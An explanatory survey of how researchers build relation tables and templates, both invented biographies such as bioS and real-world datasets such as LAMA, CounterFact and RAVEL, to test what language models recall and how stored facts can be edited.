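# Relation tables and templates for testing what language models recall and how their stored facts can be edited

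## What relation tables are and why models are tested with them

A relation table lists facts in a fixed form. Each entry names an entity, a kind of fact, and the value that completes it, as in (Anya Briar Forger, birth city, Princeton, NJ). Researchers use these tables to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can write training text that contains exactly the facts they want, ask a model for each fact, grade the answers automatically, and see what happens when they try to change one fact without affecting the others.

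In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people to know every sentence their models had received about each person. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, is the running example from here on.

### How a model produces a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

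$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers revises in sequence. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state of the last token. To get a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, usually several times for an answer like "Princeton, NJ".

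A model's weights are the numbers that determine its predictions. Training adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Afterwards, they normally stay fixed while the model answers questions. They contain no entry for Anya that a researcher could open and read, which is the practical reason for testing models with tables.

So the claim that a fact is stored in the weights starts out as a claim about behaviour. Someone feeds the model "Anya Briar Forger was born in", with Princeton nowhere in the input, and the model ranks Princeton first. The input did not supply the city, so the weights must have. (Or the model made a lucky guess at a common city, a possibility that every scoring method has to deal with.)

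### One row and its uses

The vocabulary is small, and Anya's birth city covers all of it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the entity the fact is about | Anya Briar Forger |
| Relation | the kind of fact | birth city |
| Attribute | the value that completes the fact | Princeton, NJ |
| Template | a sentence with blanks | "{subject} was born in {attribute}" |
| Training sentence | the template with both blanks filled | "Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton, NJ." |
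| Recall prompt | a sentence or question that stops before the attribute | "Anya Briar Forger was born in" |
| Edit request | an instruction to replace one attribute | birth city of Anya Briar Forger: from Princeton, NJ to Madison, WI |

Many papers call the attribute the "object" and write a fact as (s, r, o). *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) writes the same fact as (s, r, a), with a for attribute.

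Anya Briar Forger's row in Allen-Zhu and Li's table has six attributes: birth date (October 2, 1996), birth city (Princeton, NJ), university (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and work city (Menlo Park, CA). The birth city can be expressed in other ways than the plain sentence in the table above. One of their biographies has the sentence "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", and the matching recall prompt is the question "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"

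The move to Madison is invented, but the form of the edit is standard. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit as inserting a new record (s, r, o\*) to replace the current one (s, r, oᶜ). The paper's method changes the model's weights so that the bare recall prompt should yield Madison with no reminder in the text. The edit should also hold when the question is reworded (generalisation), and it should not change the model's answers about other people born in Princeton (locality).

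### Recall, copying and recitation

If a prompt says "Anya Briar Forger was born in Madison, WI" and then asks where she was born, a model that answers "Madison" may have copied it from the prompt. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) calls what is stored in the weights parametric knowledge and what is in the prompt contextual information. Factual recall, as used here, means producing an attribute from the weights alone.

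A model that copies an answer from the prompt may still store the correct fact. Farahani and colleagues chose questions that their models could answer correctly unaided, then added a false but authoritative-sounding statement to the prompt. Correct answers fell to nearly zero. They then computed a direction in the hidden states that separates relevant from irrelevant contexts, and added a multiple of it at an early layer while Gemma2-2B was processing the false answer in the prompt. This restored 66% of the correct answers on one question set, so the facts were still in the weights and the prompt had overridden them.

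The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model favours the prompt over a stored fact when it had no fact to recall. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts which state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. They did the same for book authors, company founders and other relations. The smaller models almost never gave the true author of a book, but the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters (weights) also named 0% of the authors correctly on a plain recall prompt, which contains no false statement. For capitals, the false statement did compete with stored facts in models from about 1.4 billion parameters upwards, which recalled at least 85% of the capitals on the plain prompt. Researchers therefore need to test plain recall before drawing any conclusion about copying from the prompt.

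Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points by rephrasing the question while keeping the model and the false statement the same. The largest change came from replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence that opens "Of course, the capital of".

Recitation is harder to tell from recall, because in both cases the answer comes from the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a model trained on Abraham Lincoln's biography. It may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly because it has memorised the sentence, and still fail when asked which city he was born in. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, defining knowledge as information abstracted from the form in which it appeared in training. Paris being the capital of France is knowledge, while the exact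 string "Paris is the capital of France" is memorisation. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) turns this distinction into two tests. The test for verbatim memorisation gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. The test for factual memorisation asks questions about facts that the model has seen only in documents.

A model can learn to reproduce facts from its training text and still fail to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography per person until it predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. When each person had five biographies with varied wording and order, the model answered 96.6% correctly.

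The newest evidence suggests that this failure does not come from storing the facts weakly, at least in the case it covers. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same invented capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Earlier, one copy had been trained on other capitals in five different forms, and the other on plain statements only. Both completed the familiar sentence for more than 99% of the capitals tested. When the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in this training, the copy trained on varied forms answered 97.7% correctly and the other 0.0%. Training the second copy four times as long on the new capitals did not raise its score. By every measure Jang and colleagues tried, the two copies had learned the new facts equally well, but they differed in which forms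 of request they could answer.

A recall prompt tests both whether a model has stored a fact and whether the prompt's wording elicits it, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two failed. The model must also produce the attribute, not just recognise it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to models from four families and found that all of them could confirm a correct answer before they could supply it.

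### From fill-in-the-blank tests to invented biographies

The practice took its present form in 2019, when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* whether a model trained only on text could serve as a database of facts. They collected existing records, most of them from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". In their test, named LAMA, they blanked out the object and had the model fill it in, as in "Dante was born in ___". By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank correctly.

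BERT-large, the best model tested, ranked the right birthplace first for 16.1% of people, compared with 4.6% for a baseline that ranks the same common birthplaces for everybody. On birth dates, BERT-large scored 1.4% and the baseline 1.9%. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, born in Florence, BERT-large listed Rome and Florence with the same score to one decimal place, then Naples, Milan and Bologna. One would expect this list from a model that has stored Conti's birthplace weakly, but also from one that has stored nothing about him and only associates his name with Italy.

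Petroni and colleagues allowed only single-token answers, which excluded answers such as "Princeton, NJ". They knew that another template might have drawn out more facts, so they argued that their scores were a lower bound on the factual knowledge a model contains. This argument accounts for wording but not for guesses, which raise scores, and they conceded that BERT's answers might rely on which names tend to occur together.

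BERT also differs from the models behind today's chatbots in that it uses the words on both sides of a blank. Those models predict each token only from the text to its left, so the blank has to come at the end of the sentence or the prompt has to explain the task. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) explained the task by instructing models to predict the missing word. They also expanded the 41 templates of a dataset descended from LAMA to 4,100, so that a single poorly suited phrasing could not determine a result.

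In 2022, Meng and colleagues used the same kind of (subject, relation, object) record that tests a model's recall to locate and edit facts inside the model. They first found which hidden states matter when a model completes a sentence about, for example, the Space Needle, and then changed the model's weights so that it placed the tower in Paris instead of Seattle. They also published CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts to write into models, with prompts for checking each edit.

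None of this gave researchers control over how the facts got into the model. Allen-Zhu and Li gained that control in 2023 by drawing people's attributes at random, putting them into template sentences and training models from scratch on the resulting dataset, which they called bioS. The format is still in use. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) is built on biographies with the same six kinds of attribute, half of them altered to contradict themselves.

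### Real facts and invented facts

Researchers have never agreed on which kind of table to prefer. With real facts, nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contained. Allen-Zhu and Li again use Lincoln as an example: a model trained on the internet may answer a question about his birthplace because it extracted the city from a biography, or because its training data contained that exact question and answer. Deleting the question and retraining would not settle which explanation is right, because the same content might remain in French, in a longer sentence, or in broken English.

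Most developers do not publish their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) required models whose complete training data are public and searchable, which rules out most models with downloadable weights, and used three. Building a search index for the training data of just one of them, OLMo 3, about six trillion tokens, took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. Researchers with an index must still decide what counts as an encounter with a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts one whenever the subject and object appear in the same sentence, even if the sentence does not state the relation. "Lincoln visited Hodgenville" would count as an encounter with the fact that he was born there. Counting is also difficult because the same entity can have several names. According to *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier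 studies of this kind typically used a single standard name for each entity.

Not knowing what a model was trained on can make a clear result hard to interpret. Fouilhé and colleagues tested an older finding that models hold on to a memorised capital more firmly when people often write about the country. They lacked the training data for most of their 31 models, so they used general word frequencies instead. The pattern appeared in 17 models but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. That model may have been trained on so much text that even the capitals of rarely mentioned countries were firmly stored, or the general word frequencies may not have matched its training data. Fouilhé and colleagues could not tell which, and it is hard to see how anyone could without access to the data.

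Invented facts remove this problem. The researcher decides how often Anya appears, in which words and next to whom. Unlike Conti's name, hers gives no hint of her birth city. Zucchet and colleagues add that almost nothing in such a table follows from anything else, so a model cannot reach a correct answer by reasoning. Invented facts also make causal claims possible, because researchers can vary the number of people and hold everything else fixed, which real biographies do not permit. Zucchet and colleagues found, for example, that a model first learns how common each attribute is, then makes no progress for a while, and then starts to learn which attributes belong to which person. The period without progress lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people in the table.

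A drawback of testing models with relation tables and templates is that the text is artificial. Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that fill-in-the-blank templates produce formulaic text, so they wrote a dataset of made-up events in the style of news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. In their experiments, models improved least at answering questions when trained on structured lists of the facts, and did better with varied documents. This makes it harder to generalise from bare table rows to web text. They also had to test each question on a strong model that had not seen the documents, because an invented fact can still be guessable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) concedes that its synthetic biographies may miss the noise and complexity of natural text.

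The usual remedy is to run the main experiment on invented facts and look for the same pattern in real ones. Davidson and colleagues did this with stock prices (heavily covered on the web), basketball scores (moderately covered) and lottery numbers (hardly covered at all). They found that commercial models showed the same lag between confirming an answer and producing it. Such a check makes it more plausible that the invented world resembles the real one, but it cannot establish the cause in the real case, where the amount of coverage is still an estimate.

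Experiments with invented tables also differ in what the models had learned beforehand. Allen-Zhu and Li, like Zucchet and colleagues, trained small models from scratch on the table alone. Ou and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues added invented facts to models already trained on a large part of the internet. They controlled the invented facts but not the earlier training, and the experiment with the two sets of capitals suggests that this earlier training can determine whether a model ever produces a new fact.

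## Tables of invented people, with U.S. cities as one column

A program filled in Anya Briar Forger's row at random. For each of the 100,000 people in bioS, it drew a first name from a list of 400, a middle name from another list of 400 and a last name from a list of 1,000. These lists allow 160 million full names, but 100,000 random draws would still produce about 31 matching pairs, so Allen-Zhu and Li had the program redraw any repeated name.

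No single part of a name identifies anyone. About 250 people share the first name Anya, about 100 share the last name Forger, and roughly one person in five has the same first and last name as somebody else. To recall Anya's birth city, a model therefore has to link Princeton to her full name.

The program then drew the attributes from these lists:

| Attribute | Possible values | Information |
|---|---|---|
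| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years from 1900 to 2099, 12 months, 28 days) | 16.0 bits |
| Birth city | 200 U.S. cities with state abbreviations | 7.6 bits |
| University | 300 U.S. institutions | 8.2 bits |
| Major | 100 subjects | 6.6 bits |
| Employer | 263 companies | 8.0 bits |
| Work city | the location of the employer's headquarters | 0 bits |

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among *n* equally likely values carries log₂ *n* bits. The days of the month stop at 28, so every date exists.

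### Why the draws are uniform and independent

Uniform means that every value in a list is equally likely to be drawn. Each city is the birthplace of about 500 people, so a model can't score well by always naming a popular one. Independent means that no draw affects another. Knowing that Anya studied at MIT doesn't help predict where she was born, so a model can learn her birth city only from a sentence that states it. A model trained from scratch can't have learned the answer elsewhere, because no text about Anya existed before the draw.

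Independence also means that the bits add up. In a later paper, Allen-Zhu and Li used this to measure how much a model can store. They counted a randomly chosen pronoun as one more bit, which gives for each person

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits.}$$

If universities partly predicted birth cities, the true total would be smaller and would have to be estimated. A model must also learn which of the 160 million possible names are in use. For 100,000 people, the names add about 10.6 bits per person and bring the whole table to about 5.8 million bits.

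Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At those rates, the table fits into 3 to 6 million parameters. The model that answered only 9.7% of questions after training on one biography per person had 124 million parameters, so its low score was not due to a lack of capacity.

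The measurement depends on the table being random. If the table were fixed, somebody could in principle build its contents into the model's design, and the weights would not need to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore proved their bound on stored information for an average over random tables.

### The one column that follows from another

Each person's work city is set by the location of their employer's headquarters instead of being drawn at random. Everyone who works for Meta Platforms, for example, works in Menlo Park, CA. This rule gives researchers an attribute that a model can work out from another attribute.

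In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li asked models for a person's employer and work city together. When the training biographies had always named the company before the city, a model could answer "Which company and where did Anya work" correctly and still fail on "Where and which company did Anya work". When each person had five biographies with the sentences shuffled, models answered almost perfectly in either order. Models trained on the fixed order seem to have learned to get the city from the company, which they could not do until they had written the company.

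This makes an average over all six attributes harder to interpret. A model that has stored the location of Meta's headquarters needs only one fact about Anya, that she works for Meta, to give both her employer and her work city correctly. About 36 of the 263 companies have their headquarters in New York, so New York is also a much better guess for a work city than any city is for a birthplace.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025) kept the same list sizes but left out the work city. Every person then has five independent facts in the same format, so the researchers could measure a model's knowledge by counting the biographies it had memorised.

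### A version for models that already know something

Ou and colleagues adapted the design to four models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text: TinyLlama, Phi-1.5 and two sizes of GPT-2. The five relations in their (s, r, a) triples are birth date, city of residence (not birth), major, university and company. One training sentence is "Liora Shane Driscoll is situated in Newport News, VA", and the matching recall prompt is "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of".

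ChatGPT supplied the lists of names and of most attributes. The list of 221 cities starts with Princeton, NJ, then New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and ends with Fargo, ND. Birth dates combine 30 days, 12 months and 126 years, so a few could fall on 30 February.

In the basic version of bioS, everyone has one biography. Ou and colleagues instead let their 50,000 people appear between 1 and 27 times, following an exponential distribution, so high counts are rare. This produces 133,408 short biographies, fewer than three per person on average, totaling 10 million tokens. The uneven counts imitate ordinary text, where a few subjects come up often and most come up rarely. They also let researchers compare people who appear once, two to five times, or more often within a single training run.

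For every four invented people, Ou and colleagues also included one celebrity name from Wikipedia and gave it random attributes from the same lists. The celebrities were meant to represent subjects the model already knew. All the models learned the new facts about celebrities more readily than the facts about invented people.

This result is hard to interpret. A model may already associate a celebrity with a real home town or university, so the random replacement may contradict what the model learned as well as add a new fact. It may also be easier to attach facts to a celebrity's name simply because the model has processed that name many times, while the invented names combine parts such as Isolde, Sparrow and Quimby, which it will seldom have seen together.

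### What real city names bring with them

For a model trained on bioS alone, "Princeton, NJ" has no meaning beyond its place in the biographies. The models of Ou and colleagues had already been trained on text that included the name, along with most of the other cities. Web text mentions New York far more often than Fargo, although both are equally likely in the table. It also mentions Princeton together with Princeton University, which is on the university list. Because the table's cities and universities are drawn independently, a biography can place a Princeton graduate in Fargo, and the model then has to learn a combination that its earlier training made unlikely.

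Some of the invented people share names with places, including the first names Abilene and Aberdeen and the last names Dover and Sheffield. Researchers who choose names at random still have to check what associations the names already have in the model.

Real city names also vary in their number of tokens, and some share a first word. Five cities on the list begin with San (San Antonio, San Diego, San Jose, San Francisco and San Bernardino), four with Santa and four with Fort. A model that produces "San" has ruled out most of the list without naming a city. This affects the results because Ou and colleagues' main measure counts a success whenever the first token of the right attribute is among the model's ten most likely tokens. They limited their analysis of the model's internals to city, major and company to get enough variety in first tokens. Universities would have given less variety,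 since so many begin with "University of".

The state abbreviation at the end of the answer, by contrast, is often too easy. All but eight of the 221 entries have a city name that occurs only once on the list, so anyone who knows the city can add the state. The exceptions are Columbus (Ohio and Georgia), Aurora (Colorado and Illinois), Glendale (Arizona and California) and Pasadena (Texas and California). These eight are the only entries where the state abbreviation tests whether the model remembers something more about the person.

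The link between city and state can even make it harder for a model to learn where a person was born. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model that, like BERT, learns by filling in hidden words. If "WA" is hidden after "Bellevue", the model can fill the blank without using the person's name. Their model did well on birth dates, whose parts are independent, and on majors, which are often single words, but it did poorly on birth cities and the other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the model having learned to connect the parts of each attribute with each other instead of with the person.

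### Made-up places

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) invented the cities as well as the 10,000 people, because their models had already trained on real text and they wanted to keep existing knowledge from interfering. They used Faker, a program that generates realistic fake data, to make 200 cities, and gave each a state abbreviation chosen at random from 56. The biographies contain places like "Amyville, GA" and "Cindyborough, AL". The companies are also invented, such as "Bell, Ramos and Romero". There is no work city, and the sixth attribute is blood type.

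These names still look American, and the state abbreviations and universities are real. But no earlier text places Amyville in Georgia, so the model has to learn both the city and the state from the biographies.

SynWikiBio, the dataset behind *Where Knowledge Collides*, goes further by making up the names of birth places, universities and companies from random letters, sometimes with a real word to mark the type, as in "Actm, Etpofnm", "University of Ukopnwm" and "Ivlpfv International". The researchers removed any name that appeared in OpenWebText, which they treat as GPT-2's training text. They also made the distinctive part of each name start with a different token, so "Uk" can only be the start of Ukopnwm. This solves the San Antonio problem and lets them follow a whole answer inside the model by following one token.

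The drawback is a much smaller and odder world, with 50 birth places, 25 universities and 32 companies. The model also never has to choose between similar names, which is part of what makes recalling real facts difficult.

In *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026) used codes instead of ordinary names. One person is "N17 N204 N6", born in "V3 V11". Each name and each attribute still takes several tokens, so the model can't identify a person or give an answer from a single token. They trained their models from scratch to compare training schedules, so the birthplaces didn't need pronounceable names.

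| Dataset | Places | Example | What remains real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | 221 U.S. cities | Newport News, VA | all places, universities and companies; some people's names |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 invented cities | Amyville, GA | state abbreviations and universities |
| SynWikiBio | 50 strings of random letters | Actm, Etpofnm | majors and work cities |
| Piterbarg and colleagues | codes | V3 V11 | only the kinds of attribute |

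Which remedy is worthwhile depends on the model. When a model learns everything from the table, real city names mainly help the people reading the results. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by replacing the attributes with random strings, varying their length from 1 to 50 tokens and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000. The models still stored about 2 bits per parameter. For a model with earlier training, invented places remove old associations, but the model must learn that Amyville exists before it can learn who was born there. Comparing Amyville with Princeton therefore changes both how familiar the name is and how much the model has to learn.

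### The correlations of real lives

Some biographies in bioS are implausible because each attribute is drawn independently. Alondra Bennett Rooney was born in 1909 and studied data science. Carlos Jameson Stokes has a birth year of 2088 and works at United Airlines. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a person's major may be unrelated to the employer's business. They did no fact-checking because their models had no earlier training that could conflict with the invented facts.

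The absurdity does no harm to a model trained on nothing else. But the table lacks the structure of real biographies, in which many people study or work near where they grew up and a name often suggests a country or a generation. A model can use such regularities to fill gaps in its memory, as BERT may have done when it produced a list of Italian cities for Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. bioS has no such regularities outside the work-city column. It can therefore show whether a model recalls an arbitrary fact, but not how a model combines a weak memory with a reasonable guess, which is probably what happens with most obscure people in real text.

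Researchers have put some of the structure back. SynWikiBio ties each company to a work city and loosely matches people's majors to their employers. Ou and colleagues restored the uneven frequencies. Gu and colleagues restored the surrounding text by mixing their biographies with ordinary web pages, which revealed an effect that experiments on biographies alone can't detect. When models train only on biographies, the amount they store grows steadily with their size. But when biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited capacity, because below a certain share the model reduces its overall prediction error more by learning from the web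 pages.

Invented names may also make a model easier to manipulate. *Where Knowledge Collides* trained one copy of each model on contradictory facts and another copy without the contradictions, then transplanted the output of one attention layer from the second copy into the first. With SynWikiBio, transplanting the best layer's output switched the answer in 61.9% of cases for Llama-3.2-1B and 58.6% for Qwen3-4B. With questions about real subjects, those figures fell to 42.5% and 27.4%, and the rate also fell for the other two models.

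The researchers suggest that the contradictions they constructed may differ from natural ones. But they also scored the answers differently, checking only the first token for invented names and the complete answer for real ones. Some of the gap may therefore arise because "Uk" alone is nearly enough to identify an invented name like Ukopnwm.

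## Tables of real people, places and companies

Researchers use tables of invented people to study how a model learns facts under controlled conditions, but they need rows about the real world to find out what it has learned from ordinary text. They copy these rows from public databases or have a language model write them, then discard many to make the experiment easier to run and interpret. The remaining rows usually cover better-known subjects and simpler relations than the original set.

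### Where the rows come from

Wikidata stores each fact as an entity, a property such as "place of birth", and a value. T-REx, a dataset from 2018, pairs 11.1 million such facts with the Wikipedia sentences that express them. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reduced T-REx to 1.2 million facts under 97 relations, for example (Carleton College, country, USA). To trace a model's answers back to its training text, they trained three models of their own. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, completed 32.4% of the facts correctly, and the smallest, with 154 million, completed 16.3%.

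Specialised databases cover a narrower subject more evenly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses 1,400 cities from GeoNames, a database of places. All have at least 30,000 inhabitants, and the set is made up of the 700 most populous and 700 drawn at random from the rest. The table's only relation is the country each city is in. It produces true sentences such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", and false ones when the wrong country is filled in.

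For *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write their table. They requested well-known entities in batches of 50 and told the model to skip any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute. They stopped adding to a category when a batch contained fewer than eight new names or the category reached about 2,000 entities. The final table has 42 relations and 4,610 entities: 1,662 buildings, 1,312 companies, 866 people, 442 films and 328 programming languages.

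The skipping rule reduces the risk of made-up facts, but it also affects who gets into the table. The example prompt for people asks for the names of the father, mother and main spouse, so the model was supposed to skip anyone whose mother it could not name with certainty, even though none of these relations appears in the final table. A list made this way will mostly contain people who have been written about a great deal, and other language models can probably recall facts about them well too.

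### Two much-used tables

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues assembled 47 relations to test whether a simple formula could read attributes from a model's hidden states. They took six of the 26 factual relations from Wikidata and the other 20 from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact. They wrote the remaining 21 relations themselves.

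| Category | Relations | Rows | Rows GPT-J answered correctly | Example of a relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | company headquarters |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | outside colour of a fruit |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | past tense of a verb |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | gender associated with an occupation |

The relations vary greatly in size. There are 994 rows for people's mothers and 674 for company headquarters, but only 24 for the capitals of countries. An average that counts each relation equally therefore gives a row about a capital roughly 40 times as much weight as a row about a mother.

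*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has fewer kinds of subject but gives several attributes for each one. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each city has values for the same six attributes, and the last two columns below show what those values would be for two U.S. cities with the same name.

| Attribute | Distinct values in RAVEL | Portland, Oregon | Portland, Maine |
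|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 158 | United States | United States |
| Continent | 6 | North America | North America |
| Language | 159 | English | English |
| Latitude | 122 | about 45.5 | about 43.7 |
| Longitude | 317 | about −122.7 | about −70.3 |
| Time zone | 267 | America/Los_Angeles | America/New_York |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. The country determines the continent, as an employer determines the work city in bioS. The time zone is a strong clue to the country but does not determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, but both are numbers, so a model could easily produce one in place of the other. The dataset tests whether researchers can change one attribute inside a model without changing the rest, and these relationships make some pairs harder to separate than others.

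### Keeping only what the model already answers

Hernandez and colleagues tested each model only on rows that it answered correctly, which makes the later experiments easier to interpret. If a researcher alters a hidden state and a correct answer becomes wrong, the alteration is the likely cause. A model that already answered wrongly may have had no stored fact to disturb, as with the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues asked about book authors.

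The filter removed about half of the factual rows for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The share of factual rows about mothers and fathers fell from 20% to 8%, while the share about the countries and continents of landmarks rose from 18% to 29%.

Some of the surviving rows may be lucky guesses. The table lists only five continents for landmarks, and a landmark's name often suggests which one is right. The filter cannot distinguish a model that has stored the continent from one that has inferred it from the name.

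The filter also gives each model a different test. GPT-2 XL correctly named about 84 of the mothers, GPT-J about 183 and LLaMA-13B about 614. A difference between two models' scores could therefore come from the models or from the people they were tested on. For the same reason, Ravfogel and colleagues warned that the scores of different models in their T-REx test were not directly comparable. They kept a fact if the first token of the right answer was among the model's three most likely tokens.

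For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 800 of 3,552 cities and the 90 of 150 templates with the highest accuracy. The model's average accuracy on these prompts was 97.1%. This makes them good for studying how successful recall works, but the results may not apply to a small town or an awkwardly worded question.

Chang and colleagues used a milder filter. They sorted facts by the number of web documents in their training data that mention both entities, from 1–10 documents up to 100,000–1,000,000. They drew up to 1,000 facts from each of six ranges, though the top range yielded only 415. In each range, they allowed at most 100 facts that all three of their models got wrong. This keeps rare facts in the test while limiting the number of questions that none of the models can answer, but the average score no longer represents T-REx as a whole.

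Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to treating the labels in a table as a record of what a model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for calling it true or false. They left such cases in and added a third category of statements about invented places, such as the city of Staakess. They generated 500 city names and kept the 219 that neither GeoNames nor a web search could match to a real city. These statements show how a model treats a subject it cannot know, although it may treat a real but obscure name differently.

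### Answers of one token

If an attribute is a single token, researchers can tell from one prediction whether the answer is right and whether an experiment has changed it. Most real attributes are longer, so Hernandez and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

How much this matters depends on the relation. With GPT-J's tokenizer, each of the 163 headquarters locations in the table starts with a different token, so the list cannot include both San Diego and San Jose. But the 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens, and the 962 mothers' names have only 380, so a model that produces "University" or "Mary" may be marked correct even if it could not produce the full name.

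Two models can also split the same attribute into different tokens. LLaMA splits years into digits, so the first token of every president's birth year in the table is "1". Hernandez and colleagues left out the two relations with years for that model because the first token was nearly always the same.

A one-token rule removes the state from the names of U.S. cities. "Portland, Maine" becomes "Portland", and the grader can no longer tell which Portland the answer refers to. The same happens with Columbus, Ohio and Columbus, Georgia.

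### One right answer and one possible subject

Some relations have several correct values. France shares borders with Spain, Germany and other countries, so a table that lists only one would mark a model wrong for naming another. Chang and colleagues removed facts with several correct values. They also removed nine relations they judged ambiguous or noisy, including "residence", "part of" and "located in the administrative territorial entity".

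Wikidata uses the last of these to connect a U.S. city with its county or state. This makes the relation ambiguous. For example, Portland is in both Multnomah County and Oregon, so either answer is correct. Removing the relation makes scoring fairer, but the table can then no longer use it to test whether a model knows which state a city is in.

Shared names cause a separate problem. A database can give Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, different identification numbers, but a prompt usually contains only the name. A model asked for Portland's time zone will probably answer Pacific, since the Oregon city is much larger and better known, and that answer is correct only for the Oregon row. A researcher who keeps only the rows answered correctly will then drop the Maine row, even if the model could have answered a question about "Portland, Maine".

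A model that confuses the two Portlands can still give the correct country, continent and language, because the cities share all three. Huang and colleagues would also accept its latitude, because they allow an error of up to two degrees and the cities' latitudes differ by less than that. Only longitude and time zone would reveal the confusion.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad handle shared city names by including a row for every country that has a city with that name, so Birmingham can correctly be placed in either the United Kingdom or the United States. This works for countries but doesn't distinguish Portland, Oregon, from Portland, Maine, because both are in the United States. A table of states built the same way would accept either Oregon or Maine, which is fair but makes the question easier.

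Researchers could drop every shared name, as Chang and colleagues dropped facts they could not match unambiguously between two versions of T-REx. They could also write "Portland, Maine" in the prompt. This identifies the city, but it gives away the answer to a question about the state and may help the model answer one about the time zone.

### Relations that fit only some subjects

In bioS, every person has a university and an employer. Real tables have gaps because most relations apply only to certain subjects. An athlete has a sport and a country has a capital, but "Which sport does France play?" has no correct answer. Gaps also occur among subjects of the same kind. A column for a city's NBA team would contain the Trail Blazers for Portland, Oregon, and nothing for Portland, Maine.

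Empty cells matter in experiments that transfer a question from one prompt to another, though not when researchers ask about one relation at a time. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) introduces ORION, a collection of tasks for such transfer experiments. One prompt might ask for Muhammad Ali's continent and another for Freddie Mercury's country. The researchers take a hidden state from the middle layers while the model processes the Ali prompt, and insert it while the model processes the Mercury prompt. If this state carries the question but not the person, the model should name Mercury's continent. Researchers can check that answer against the table only if the table includes his continent.

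Variengien and Winsor concluded that existing datasets, including CounterFact, were unsuitable because their relations apply only to some of the subjects. They therefore made two tables in which every relation applies to every subject. For the first, they took the 4,000 most popular people, half of them men and half women, from a database of notable people and recorded each person's gender, continent and nationality. For the second, they took countries from an open-source list and asked three questions about each, such as what its capital is.

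They also required every answer to be a single token and no two questions about the same subject to share an answer. Yankee Stadium would break the second rule in a table of cities and states. It is in New York City and New York State, so the answer "New York" would not show which question the model had answered.

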